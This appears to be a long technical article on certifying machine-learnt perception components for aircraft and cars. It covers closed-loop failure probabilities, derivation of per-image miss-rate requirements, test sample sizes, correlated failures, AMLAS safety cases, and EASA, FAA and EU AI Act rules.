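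The published probabilities can be used to calculate how likely one failure is. The aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight ahead. In 26.6% of cases the controller turns it right, mostly because the network has wrongly reported a turn to the left. The aircraft is now to the right of the line and pointing right. In 3.7% of such cases, another mistake makes the controller turn it right again, which in this model breaks the 35-degree limit. The probability of both is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%. The model is too coarse for this to be an estimate for a real aircraft, but the calculation accounts for the first mistake changing what the camera sees next.

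Păsăreanu and colleagues then added a guard, which checks the values inside the network for patterns associated with large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after too many rejections in a row it stops. About 82% of the images passed. Accuracy on these images rose only to 66% for position and 76% for heading, but the probability of the failure just described fell to about 0.4%. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that a check of local robustness could also serve as a guard, if it is fast enough. The property would then have a specific function in the system, and engineers could calculate how much it helps.

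The analysis can also identify properties worth proving. In the 1,027 images taken far from the line, TaxiNet never put the aircraft on the wrong side. With that many images, the true rate of this error could still be as high as about 0.3%. A formal proof that the error never occurs would let an engineer use a probability of exactly zero in the closed-loop calculation.

The calculation assumes that the images represent real conditions and that each new image is an independent draw. But if poor light causes one mistake, the next image will usually be poorly lit too. Suppose a network is wrong 1% of the time in bright light and 21% of the time in the dark, and the two conditions are equally common. With independent draws, the probability of two mistakes in a row is 0.11², or about 1.2%. If the light stays the same, it is the average of 0.01² and 0.21², or about 2.2%. *Scenario-based Compositional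 Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) therefore describes separate tables of TaxiNet's mistakes for bright and dark images, and a 20-step analysis for each condition.

### Looking inside a landing system

Test images can't represent every condition, so some researchers also examine how a network reaches its answer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find the four corners of a runway in images from two simulators and two collections of satellite pictures. They wanted evidence that it relied on the runway rather than, for example, the colours typical of one simulator.

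The network divides an image into 256 patches and describes each with a list of 384 numbers, z. Valentin and colleagues found 512 patterns, d₁ to d₅₁₂, such that they could approximate each list by adding up at most eight of them:

z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂

Most of the multipliers x are therefore zero. A pattern counted as "content" if it appeared about equally often in all four image sources, and as "style" if it was concentrated in some of them. The cutoff put half of the patterns in each group. In the examples examined, content patterns responded to things like runway edges and threshold markings, and style patterns responded to textures and artefacts of one source.

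They then calculated how much each pattern contributes to the final answer, from how often it appears, how strongly, and how much weight the last layer gives it. Content patterns accounted for about 82% of the total. They accounted for 80% in a second version of the network, which was not pretrained on other images as the first was. But the second version was much less accurate, with a median error on test images of 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first. Errors of more than two pixels can put the estimated position of the aircraft wrong by hundreds of metres. A certifier therefore can't use the content share to decide which version to trust.

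The patterns may be more useful for monitoring the network in flight. Valentin and colleagues built a monitor that checks whether enough of the expected patterns are present, using only 34 of the 512. Given one image with a runway and one without, the monitor ranks the runway image higher about 96% of the time. But in all the images it was supposed to reject, the four runway corners were outside the picture, so the experiment didn't test whether it can detect when the network misplaces the corners of a visible runway.

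The division into content and style also depends on the four image sources. If all four showed only clear skies, a pattern that responds to clear sky would count as content, and a reviewer might mistake it for evidence that the network had detected the runway.

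## How does a system's safety target become a requirement on the model?

The collision-avoidance and taxiing studies began with a finished network and worked out how it would affect an aircraft. Before training a model, developers also have to work in the other direction, from the safety assessment's limit on how often a harmful event may happen to how accurate the model must be. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, point out that engineers generally can't measure risk directly on a model. They can count its wrong answers, but some are more dangerous than others. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than reading it as 30.

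### An alert for No Entry signs

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, works through the translation for an aircraft braking aid. The system watches for the No Entry signs that mark restricted areas of an airport. A camera on the aircraft supplies images to a neural network, which reports for each one whether it contains a sign. A simple program collects 12 of these answers in a row. If at least 6 are detections, it confirms the sign, and the system alerts the crew. (The full system can also brake by itself, but Pai leaves that function out.)

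The number of images depends on how quickly the aircraft can stop. It taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, so it covers 46 metres in the 3 seconds the pilot takes to react, and another 20 metres while braking. The system has to recognise a sign from 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to confirm it. Twelve images fit into that time at about ten a second.

A missing alert counts as a "minor" failure condition, because pilots are supposed to look out for the signs themselves and the alert is an extra barrier. The limit for a minor condition is 10⁻³ per flight hour. An earlier safety assessment of the same system, by Dmitriev and colleagues, used a fault tree to divide this limit among the parts. It allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs, then halved that figure because an average flight passes two such signs. Pai keeps the resulting requirement that the component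 miss a No Entry sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations, or one in 5,000.

Engineers don't give conventional software a failure probability, but Pai argues that a trained network can have one. A frozen network always gives the same answer to the same image, so its mistakes aren't random, but the images that reach it are. Its probability of failure is therefore the total probability of all the images that it gets wrong:

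P(failure) = Σ P(x), added up over every image x with a wrong answer

For a yes-or-no question, Pai proves that this equals the generalisation error if every wrong answer counts as 1 and every right answer as 0. Developers already estimate the generalisation error when they test a model, so engineers can put it into the same tree as the failure rate of a valve.

### From twelve images to one sign

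Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. Suppose for now that the images are independent, so that a miss in one makes a miss in the next no more likely. The probability of missing the sign in, say, the first i images and detecting it in the rest is then pⁱ(1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ. The i misses could also fall elsewhere among the 12 images, and the number of possible arrangements is

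C(12, i) = 12! / (i! (12 − i)!)

The system fails to confirm the sign if the network misses it in seven or more images, which leaves at most five detections. Adding up these cases gives

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ(1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

At p = 0.1, the term for seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The term for eight is 495 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9⁴, or about 0.3 × 10⁻⁵, and the others are negligible. The total is 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. So a network that misses the sign in one image out of ten could be part of a system that misses only one sign in 20,000.

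To find the highest acceptable miss rate, an engineer raises p until the formula's result reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The formula gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ at p = 0.12 and 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ at p = 0.13, and it reaches the limit at about p = 0.124. Pai uses this value as the maximum generalisation error and requires a miss rate of no more than 0.1 in tests, which leaves a margin.

The highest acceptable miss rate per image also depends on how many detections are needed to confirm a sign. Dmitriev and colleagues had required five instead of six and, using a different formula (the Poisson distribution), allowed a miss rate of 0.19 per image. By Pai's formula, a system with those settings would miss 4 × 10⁻⁴ of the signs, twice the limit. With five detections, the highest acceptable rate is about 0.177.

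Requiring fewer detections lets the network miss the sign in more images but causes more false alarms. Suppose the network reports a sign in 10% of images that contain none. If those mistakes are independent, six or more will occur in about 0.05% of 12-image sequences, and five or more in 0.43%. Pai considers only missed signs and acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

### How many test images?

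A test gives only an estimate of the miss rate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the probability that an estimate from n independent samples is wrong by more than ε:

P(error > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

If the engineer wants this probability to be at most δ, the number of samples has to be at least

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai sets δ to 0.001 and ε to 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124. The formula gives 7.601 / 0.000288, or 26,393 samples after rounding up. If the network misses the sign in 10% of these images, its true miss rate is very probably below 11.2%. Using the whole gap as the tolerance would reduce the number of samples to about 6,600, because that number is inversely proportional to the square of ε.

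These samples have to be independent. Twelve images from one approach to one sign are nearly identical, so developers can't count 2,200 approaches as 26,400 samples. They may need more than 26,000 separate approaches, with a mix of airports, weather and light that represents the conditions of use.

### When the images fail together

The binomial formula has the same weakness. Its 12 images come from one camera within little more than a second, and a low sun or a dirty sign could spoil all of them. If the network either detects the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12, the probability of missing the sign equals the miss rate per image, p. At p = 0.1, the system would then miss one sign in ten, which is about 2,000 times the rate the formula predicts for the same p and 500 times the limit.

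Much less correlation is enough to push the system over the limit. If one sign in 1,000 is unreadable throughout the approach, the system will miss at least 0.1% of signs, five times the limit. But the miss rate per image rises by only about 0.001, a twelfth of the error that Pai's test allows, so the test would probably not reveal the problem.

Engineers met this difficulty earlier, when they tried to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking the majority result. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper, Butler and Finelli calculate that if three programs each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, two of them should fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written programs on a million inputs, the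 programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. There is less reason to expect independence in the braking aid, since all 12 answers come from one network and one sign.

Butler and Finelli also show that a test can easily miss joint failures. Suppose each program fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely include no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, but the real rate would be more than 300 times higher.

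Pai agrees that the images are not independent and assumes independence only to set the requirements, which engineers must then verify on realistic, correlated images. This is a reasonable way to choose a goal for developers, but Pai also concludes that any network shown to meet the requirements will meet the safety target. That doesn't follow from the limits per image, because a network can satisfy them and still miss every image of one sign in ten.

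The first requirement on Pai's list is the safety target itself, which allows a miss in fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. Pai sets the requirements but doesn't test a network against them, so someone still has to show that a real component meets the target.

Engineers could test a target this modest directly. If the system missed one sign in 5,000, the probability that it would confirm every sign in n independent approaches would be 0.9998ⁿ, which falls below 5% at about 15,000 approaches. So 15,000 approaches without a missed sign would support the target with 95% confidence, however strongly the 12 images within an approach are correlated. For 99.9% confidence, engineers would need about 34,500 approaches, which is not far above the 26,393 independent images in Pai's test. Testing whole approaches would also demonstrate the rate of missed signs that the fault tree needs. The limit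 of 0.1 per image would still help developers judge a network during training.

A count of missed signs is enough here because the network only triggers an alert. A network that steers the aircraft would also need a closed-loop analysis.

### Building up from small regions

Engineers can also start with the trained model and calculate how often it will fail in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, do this for classifiers by combining robustness with an operational profile, which describes how often each possible input will occur in use. Their method has four steps:

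1. Divide the possible inputs into regions so small that every input in a region has the same right answer.
2. Estimate Opᵢ, the probability that the next input will fall in region i.
3. Estimate λᵢ, the probability that the model gives a wrong answer to an input from region i.
4. Multiply the two for each region and add up the results: λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ.

Step 3 uses robustness, but the model has to give the right answer throughout the region, not just the same answer. A network like the all-zero one therefore doesn't meet the requirement just by being robust.

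Suppose there are only three regions:

| Region | How often it occurs | Evidence | Failure rate in the region | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | A verifier proves the answer right throughout | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9% | 10 wrong answers in 1,000 random samples | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| C | 1% | A proof covers 80% of the region, and the engineer counts the rest as wrong | 0.2 | 0.0020 |

The model's overall failure rate is 0.0029, and region C contributes more than two thirds of it despite occurring least often. If the aircraft moves to an airport where C occurs 5% of the time and A 86%, the failure rate rises to 0.0109, almost four times as high, even though the model and all the proofs are unchanged. This calculation quantifies how much a robustness proof contributes to the safety argument, because a proof that covers a common region removes more risk than one that covers a rare region.

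Dong and colleagues tried the method on an artificial problem in which a classifier sorts points in a square into two categories. They divided the square into 62,500 regions. The classifier got 1.8% of the test points wrong, but its estimated failure rate in use was 0.49%. The estimate would have been 0.30% if all the regions had counted equally. Weighting the regions by how often points occur in them raised the estimate because most of the mistakes were near the border between the categories, where points were also most common.

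They also applied it to a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. Training the robot's network to be more robust lowered its average precision, a common accuracy score, from 0.98 to nearly 0.81. Such training raised the estimated reliability in most of their experiments, but here the loss of accuracy was large enough to lower it, so choosing a network for robustness alone would have meant choosing the less reliable one.

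The method relies on several assumptions that are hard to check for images. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so nobody can examine them all. Dong and colleagues use a second network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers, estimate how common such images are, and test only a sample of regions. The result depends on whether those numbers capture what makes one image more likely than another. Developers also often collect similar numbers of images for every category, however common each category is in use, so the categories are weighted wrongly unless someone corrects for this.

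A more serious problem is that most regions contain no labelled image, so the right answer there is unknown. Dong and colleagues assume that the model is usually correct and treat its most common answer in such a region as the right one. Suppose nobody photographed No Entry signs in fog, and the network misses every such sign. Its answers would all agree, so the method would record no failures in fog. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest paying people to label more images, but somebody first has to suspect that the model does badly in that region.

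These limits matter more as the target gets stricter. To support a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per input, engineers would have to show that fewer than one in a billion inputs fall in regions where the model always fails, and a few million images aren't enough to show that.

If engineers know which conditions can lead to an accident, the system can check for them during operation. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) uses a fault tree for a self-parking car to identify conditions, such as darkness, fog and speed, that could lead to hitting a pedestrian. The car measures these conditions as it drives and uses them to estimate how reliable its object detector is at that moment, instead of relying on a single average. The estimate accounts only for conditions that the engineers thought to include.

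Both routes need a target to compare the result with, and for some new machines nobody has set one. Dong and colleagues suggest that an underwater robot that inspects pipelines and cables should be at least as safe as human divers and remote operators, but they found too few statistics on the safety of those workers to derive a number.

### Joining the claims in one argument

A calculation such as Pai's covers one step between a hazard and a trained model. Engineers often present all the steps in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The University of York's AMLAS is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learnt component. Its six stages are defining the component's role, setting its requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and installing it in the system.

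Each stage comes with a template in which a claim rests on narrower claims and finally on evidence. Engineers fill in the templates for their own component. For the No Entry signs, the main claims might be:

1. **The component is safe enough for its role.** In its operational design domain, it misses a sign in fewer than one taxi operation in 5,000.
2. **The requirement on the model is the right one.** A network that misses the sign in at most 10% of images is accurate enough to support claim 1. The evidence is Pai's calculation, along with expert reviews or simulations.
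3. **The model meets that requirement.** The evidence includes tests on images that the developers did not use in training, and tests or proofs of robustness to changes in light and weather.
4. **The model still meets it on the aircraft.** The evidence comes from tests with the real camera and computer.

This structure lets a reviewer see which assumption supports which claim, though it doesn't make the assumptions any more likely to be true. Claim 2, for example, depends on the images being independent, and a reviewer who doubts that could ask for the direct test of 15,000 approaches instead.

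Under AMLAS, developers also provide evidence about the data and the training process, such as whether the images are relevant, complete, accurately labelled and balanced. This evidence supports confidence in the claims about the model. Developers don't have to work out what each mislabelled image would do to the aircraft, which the French working group found intractable, but they still have a reason to prevent labelling mistakes.

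Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, apply AMLAS to a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs. They begin with the number of missed signs per 1,000 miles that would be acceptable in comparison with a careful human driver. They then consider how many stop signs a car passes in that distance, how many images it takes of each, and how far away it has to begin braking. From this they derive three requirements:

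- The detector finds a stop sign in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of it.
- It reports a stop sign that isn't there in less than 1% of images.
- It places the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The reasoning is similar to Pai's, but the article gives no acceptable number of misses and no calculation that leads to 95%, so a reviewer can follow the steps but can't check the result. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Shahbeigi, 2025) surveys other ways of writing such requirements, but according to Pai it doesn't specifically explain how to derive them from a system's safety objectives.

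Paterson and colleagues then replace the three requirements with one combined score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90 in rain, fog, glare and other difficult conditions. This is convenient for developers, but an improvement in locating signs could hide an increase in missed ones. They therefore require a justification that any detector with this score also meets the three original requirements. In earlier guidance, Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying too much on a single measure.

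An AMLAS argument explicitly assumes that the system's engineers gave the component the right safety requirements. If they had overlooked a hazard, even a perfect AMLAS argument would leave it uncontrolled. The York researchers later published separate guidance, SACE, on the safety of the whole system in its environment. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes SACE as sitting above AMLAS.

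### Testing the whole system instead

All these translations would be unnecessary if engineers could run the complete system for long enough and count the accidents. Suppose the true rate of catastrophic failures is r per hour. The probability of no failure in T hours is e^(−rT). To support a limit of r with 95% confidence, the test has to run without a failure until this probability falls to 5%:

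T = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

The limit for catastrophic failures of an airliner is 10⁻⁹ per hour, so T is about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years, and a single failure would lengthen the test. If the developers changed the software during the test, the hours flown before the change would be evidence about a different system.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion with a slightly different target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, an engineer testing one copy of the system would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure, and testing 10,000 copies would only shorten the wait to 114 years. Correcting mistakes during the test and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help enough. For six experimental programs, they calculated that finding the last mistake that had to be fixed would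 alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, a comparable test takes 1.3 years. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so the exception doesn't apply to them. An image classifier can process stored images much faster than they arrive in flight, but its developers still need billions of representative images and the correct label for each.

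The argument is about extreme targets and doesn't rule out measuring software reliability. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that a developer who only follows a standard when measurement is possible may miss a chance to reduce risk. Engineers can test whether the No Entry alert meets its target, but they can't do this for a network whose mistake could destroy an airliner.

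### When there are enough crashes to count

Companies can measure safety more directly in road traffic, because injuries are far more common there than airliner crashes. Suppose a company's driverless taxis have covered 270 million miles on roads where human drivers have one injury crash per million miles. Human drivers would have had about 270 such crashes, and chance would rarely move the count by more than about 35. If the taxis had only 90, the company could be confident that they caused fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This count measures harm from the whole system in real traffic, so the company doesn't have to derive that harm from the accuracy of a camera's neural network or assume that mistakes are independent.

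Even this record of 270 million miles is short by aviation standards. At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, it amounts to 13.5 million hours, less than half a percent of the 3 billion hours needed for a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. If a type of accident had never happened in those miles, the company could say with 95% confidence only that it happens less than about once in 90 million miles.

A system with a good average safety record can also be dangerous in rare situations. Suppose the taxis tend to drive into freeway lanes closed for construction, but have not yet hurt anyone there. The problem would not show up in the crash statistics, because they count only crashes with injuries. They are also averaged over all the miles the cars drove, so a rare situation such as a freeway closure has little effect on them even if the cars handle it badly. In Dong and colleagues' calculation, a closure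 would be a region with a high failure rate and a very small weight. But for a car that has reached the closure, only the failure rate matters, and several cars with the same software may make the same mistake there.

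## How do regulators and standards use the properties?

A new aircraft component has no crash record, so its maker has to convince an authority with other evidence before anyone flies with it. For machine learning, aviation authorities expect the maker to control how it collects data and trains the model, and also to test the finished model or prove properties of it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published the most detailed version of this approach.

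### Learning assurance

In Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning (March 2024), EASA extends development assurance to errors in the learning process and calls the result learning assurance. The finished component must meet its requirements and have "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities".

Aircraft engineers often draw a development project as a V. They work down the left side from the system's requirements to the detailed design, then up the right side through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA adds a second V for the learning, which makes a W:

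1. Developers write requirements for the machine-learnt component, including its operational design domain and the quality of its data.
2. They collect, label and check the data, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They choose a type of model and the training settings, and train the model.
4. They check the trained model on the test set.
5. They convert the model into a program for the onboard computer and check that program too.
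6. They check the whole component against its requirements and install it in the system.

Each step has numbered objectives. These are some of the most important for a supervised model:

| Objective | What the developers have to do |
|---|---|
| DM-07 | Check that the data are complete, representative, correct and traceable to their source |
| LM-02 | Set requirements for training, including the loss function, the starting weights, other settings and acceptable levels of robustness |
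| LM-04, LM-14 | State how much worse the model could do in use than in development, and check this on the test set |
| LM-07 | Show that the training is reproducible |
| LM-11 | Analyse how changes in the data, the starting weights or the settings affect the trained model |
| LM-12 | Check that the model's answers stay stable under disturbances such as sensor noise, throughout the operational design domain |
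| LM-13 | Check the model in adverse conditions, including snow or fog, unfamiliar inputs and inputs designed to mislead it |

LM-02 covers much the same choices as the French group's first plan, such as the activation function and the starting weights. But EASA only asks developers to set and justify requirements for these choices, not to calculate how each one affects the aircraft's safety. Developers must also record the loss during training. The all-zero network would show up in that record, but a slightly unsuitable learning rate could produce a normal record, so developers would have to find its effects by checking the finished model.

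LM-11 is about the training recipe, while LM-12 is about the finished model and is close to local robustness. EASA lets developers choose how to measure both and what level is acceptable, and the choice of measure matters a lot for LM-11. Summers and Dinneen found that networks trained with the same recipe can be almost equally accurate and still disagree on many images, so a developer who reported only accuracy would make the recipe look far more stable than one who reported the disagreements.

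### A guarantee that is usually too loose

LM-04 asks for a limit on the gap between a model's error in development and its error in use. Statistical learning theory provides one such limit, which depends on the VC dimension, d. For a model that sorts inputs into two categories, d is the largest number of examples that this type of model can label in every possible way. With n training examples, and a chance of at most δ that the limit is wrong,

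gap < √[(d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Suppose d is one million, which is modest for a large network, and the developers have 10 million independent images. With δ = 0.001, the formula gives a gap of 0.55. A network that gets 1% of its training images wrong could then get 56% wrong in use, so the guarantee is useless. To reduce the gap to one percentage point, the developers would need about 124 billion images.

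EASA concedes that for large models these limits are "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data". In the meantime it suggests limits that developers calculate from a separate test set and that don't depend on the model's complexity. Hoeffding's inequality, which Pai used for the No Entry signs, is a simple example. With it, about 38,000 independent test images are enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point with 99.9% confidence.

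This requires a large test set that developers can't use for anything else. If they correct the model after seeing the results, they may need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design. A tolerance of one percentage point is also far too coarse to directly support an objective such as 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

### Are the data good enough?

A limit calculated from test images holds only if those images represent the conditions of use, so LM-04 depends on DM-07. EASA commissioned a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways to meet such objectives. According to *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), the project covered generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and robustness.

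MLEAP did not find a general test for complete data. Drawing on its results, EASA says that developers must assess completeness case by case, with several methods and, in most cases, a lot of expert judgement. The methods include the following:

- **Counting.** Developers divide the operational design domain into boxes and count the examples in each. Five conditions with ten ranges each give 100,000 boxes.
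- **Plotting.** They reduce each example to two or three numbers, plot them all and look for empty areas.
- **Measuring complexity.** They use entropy, a measure of how varied the data are, to find complicated regions that probably need more examples.
- **Comparing.** They check whether the training and test sets resemble each other.

Counting works for measurable conditions, such as altitude or time of day, but EASA points out that nobody can list every possible background in an image. Experts also have to choose the right conditions. If they leave out whether the runway is wet, every box may be full even though all the photographs come from dry days. Comparing the training and test sets wouldn't reveal the gap, since both would lack wet runways.

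Completeness can also conflict with representativeness. If one approach in 1,000 takes place in fog, a representative set of 38,000 test images contains about 38 foggy ones, too few to judge how well the detector works in fog. Adding several thousand foggy images would fix this but make the average error misleading. Developers would have to weight the results by how often each condition occurs, as Dong and colleagues do with their regions.

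### Proofs of robustness

LM-12 covers the whole operational design domain, which no set of local proofs around individual images can do. EASA considers formal verification promising for LM-13 but notes that, given the research at the time, it seemed limited to local evaluations. EASA also suggests that developers could use verifiers to find inputs that mislead the model, add them to the data and retrain. They would then need to check the new model from the start, because retraining can change its answers on other inputs.

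Small networks are easier to verify. Cofer (2023) reports that a joint Collins Aerospace and EASA project on formal methods proposed using them to meet several key objectives. The project's example was a network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts. This is one of the tasks on which the leading tool in the 2026 verification competition answered every question. A developer with a network of this size can therefore get definite answers about precisely stated properties, which nobody can yet expect for a large runway detector.

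EASA also limits what developers can use machine learning for, whatever evidence they have. At first it will accept supervised models only in components at development assurance level C or lower. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled training data, the highest level is D. Developers may not assign a lower level to parts inside the machine-learnt component, although they sometimes can in a conventional system with redundant parts. These limits exclude a runway detector whose mistakes could destroy an airliner.

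Even at the permitted levels, EASA expects that developers may not understand a model well enough to meet every objective. They must then address the remaining risk in some other way. The component's requirements must also include in-flight monitoring so the system can detect inputs outside the operational design domain.

### From guidance to rules

The Concept Paper is guidance, but EASA has made it binding in individual projects. After manufacturers proposed aircraft systems containing neural networks, EASA issued a special condition, a requirement for technology that the existing rules don't cover adequately. The special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), refers to the rules for small aeroplanes and requires the applicant to comply with every applicable objective from the first issue of the Concept Paper.

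In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a draft set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It covers systems that assist people or work with them under their supervision. EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the requirements depend on how much authority the system has and how far it affects safety. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses by September. The draft rules are general, and a second proposal will connect them to particular areas of aviation, so a maker can't yet use them as a finished route to approval.

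In June 2026, EASA released a draft of Issue 03 for comment, which extends the guidance to harder cases (EASA, 2026). It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent.

EASA's account from September 2026 still combines evidence about training with evidence about the trained model's properties. EASA advises other authorities to ask how developers selected and labelled their data, and how they checked that the model generalises and is robust. It adds that "the behaviour of the model cannot be separated from the data" and the learning process. Although the frozen weights determine every answer, whatever data produced them, an authority can examine only a small share of the possible answers, so it needs to know about the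 data to judge what the rest are likely to be.

### An industry standard that is late

Since 2019, SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been working on an equivalent of DO-178C for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It would let a maker show compliance once for both the US and European authorities.

The SAE International and EUROCAE committee starts from the same point as the French group. According to its *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, the detailed design that a machine produces is "not directly traceable to functional needs". The committee drew on the French white paper and AMLAS, and its draft standard uses the same W-shaped process and idea of learning assurance as EASA. The first issue covers only offline supervised learning, up to level C, so developers can't use the standard if the safety assessment requires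 a higher level.

The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then planned to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft and now gives a target publication date of 31 December 2026. The group next meets on 7 December. Supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027, so the first users may have to interpret the standard without them.

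The delay affects EASA, which wants to use the standard in its own rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on evaluating the model that will fly.

### The FAA starts with applications

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety contains no detailed objectives like EASA's. The agency wants makers to use existing procedures unless these are clearly inadequate, and to start with simple, less critical functions. It separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use, and will address learned systems first.

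When a project raises a new problem, the FAA and the maker agree on a solution and record it in an issue paper. Collins did this for its cruising-altitude network. It submitted a description of the network and its operational design domain, the data and training procedure, and the test results, so the FAA looked at the training too, even though it emphasizes the finished model. Collins engineer Kyle Ford says in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) that this took more than a year of direct work with the FAA, and that the aim was to test the route to certification rather than add a new capability.

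In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics for which it expects makers to set requirements and provide evidence. Most have a close counterpart at EASA:

| FAA characteristic | Meaning | Closest EASA objective |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the model's answers match the expected ones in the data | LM-09 (performance on the test set) |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its operational design domain | LM-10 (tests against requirements), LM-13 |
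| Expected error | The statistical error when the model makes predictions | LM-04 |
| Level of confidence | How good the model's answers are, as a statistical measure | LM-04 |
| Sensitivity | How much the answer changes when the input changes | LM-12 |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | DM-07 |

The two authorities largely agree on what to check in a model. They disagree more about how much evidence to demand from the training process, and whether to write the general rules before or after the first approvals. EASA's approach lets a maker see the requirements in advance, but some may prove impractical. The FAA's approach tests each requirement on a real product, but the next maker, with a different product, may have to negotiate again. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that without a common process, companies may have to certify the same system twice, at a cost that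 could keep machine learning out of aircraft.

### Cars, general standards and the AI Act

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard. It supplements ISO 26262 and covers the whole life of an AI component, from safety requirements and data to testing and monitoring on the road. Properties such as robustness help engineers find out why a component might perform badly. The carmaker then brings the evidence together in an argument that the vehicle is safe enough, an approach closer to AMLAS than to a checklist.

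The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in any industry. The first part (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods for assessing it, and the second (2023) explains how to use the formal ones. Engineers can use these documents to state a robustness property precisely and choose a way to check it, but they still have to decide which disturbances matter and how much robustness their system needs.

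Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout their life. The article contains no figures, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for writing standards that make it more specific. The Act originally set a start date of August 2026 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. In November 2025, with the standards still unfinished, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

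Article 15 doesn't apply directly to aircraft, trains or cars. The Act leaves these to their own safety laws, but future rules under those laws must take the Act's requirements into account. Article 108 sets this requirement for aviation, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response. A runway detector will therefore have to meet aviation rules that reflect Article 15.

Providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate obligations. They must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. These obligations don't resemble a component specification. Engineers can state what error is acceptable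 for a runway detector because it has one job and a describable set of inputs, but a general-purpose model can receive almost any request, and its provider can't know every system that will contain it.

### Does machine learning need new concepts?

Ford argues that certifiers don't need to "reinvent assurance" for neural networks, because they should verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains one. *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II*, a talk in NASA's archive, presents a workflow for machine learning at levels C and D that meets all the objectives of existing standards. It also acknowledges that those standards are fundamentally incompatible with machine learning in several ways.

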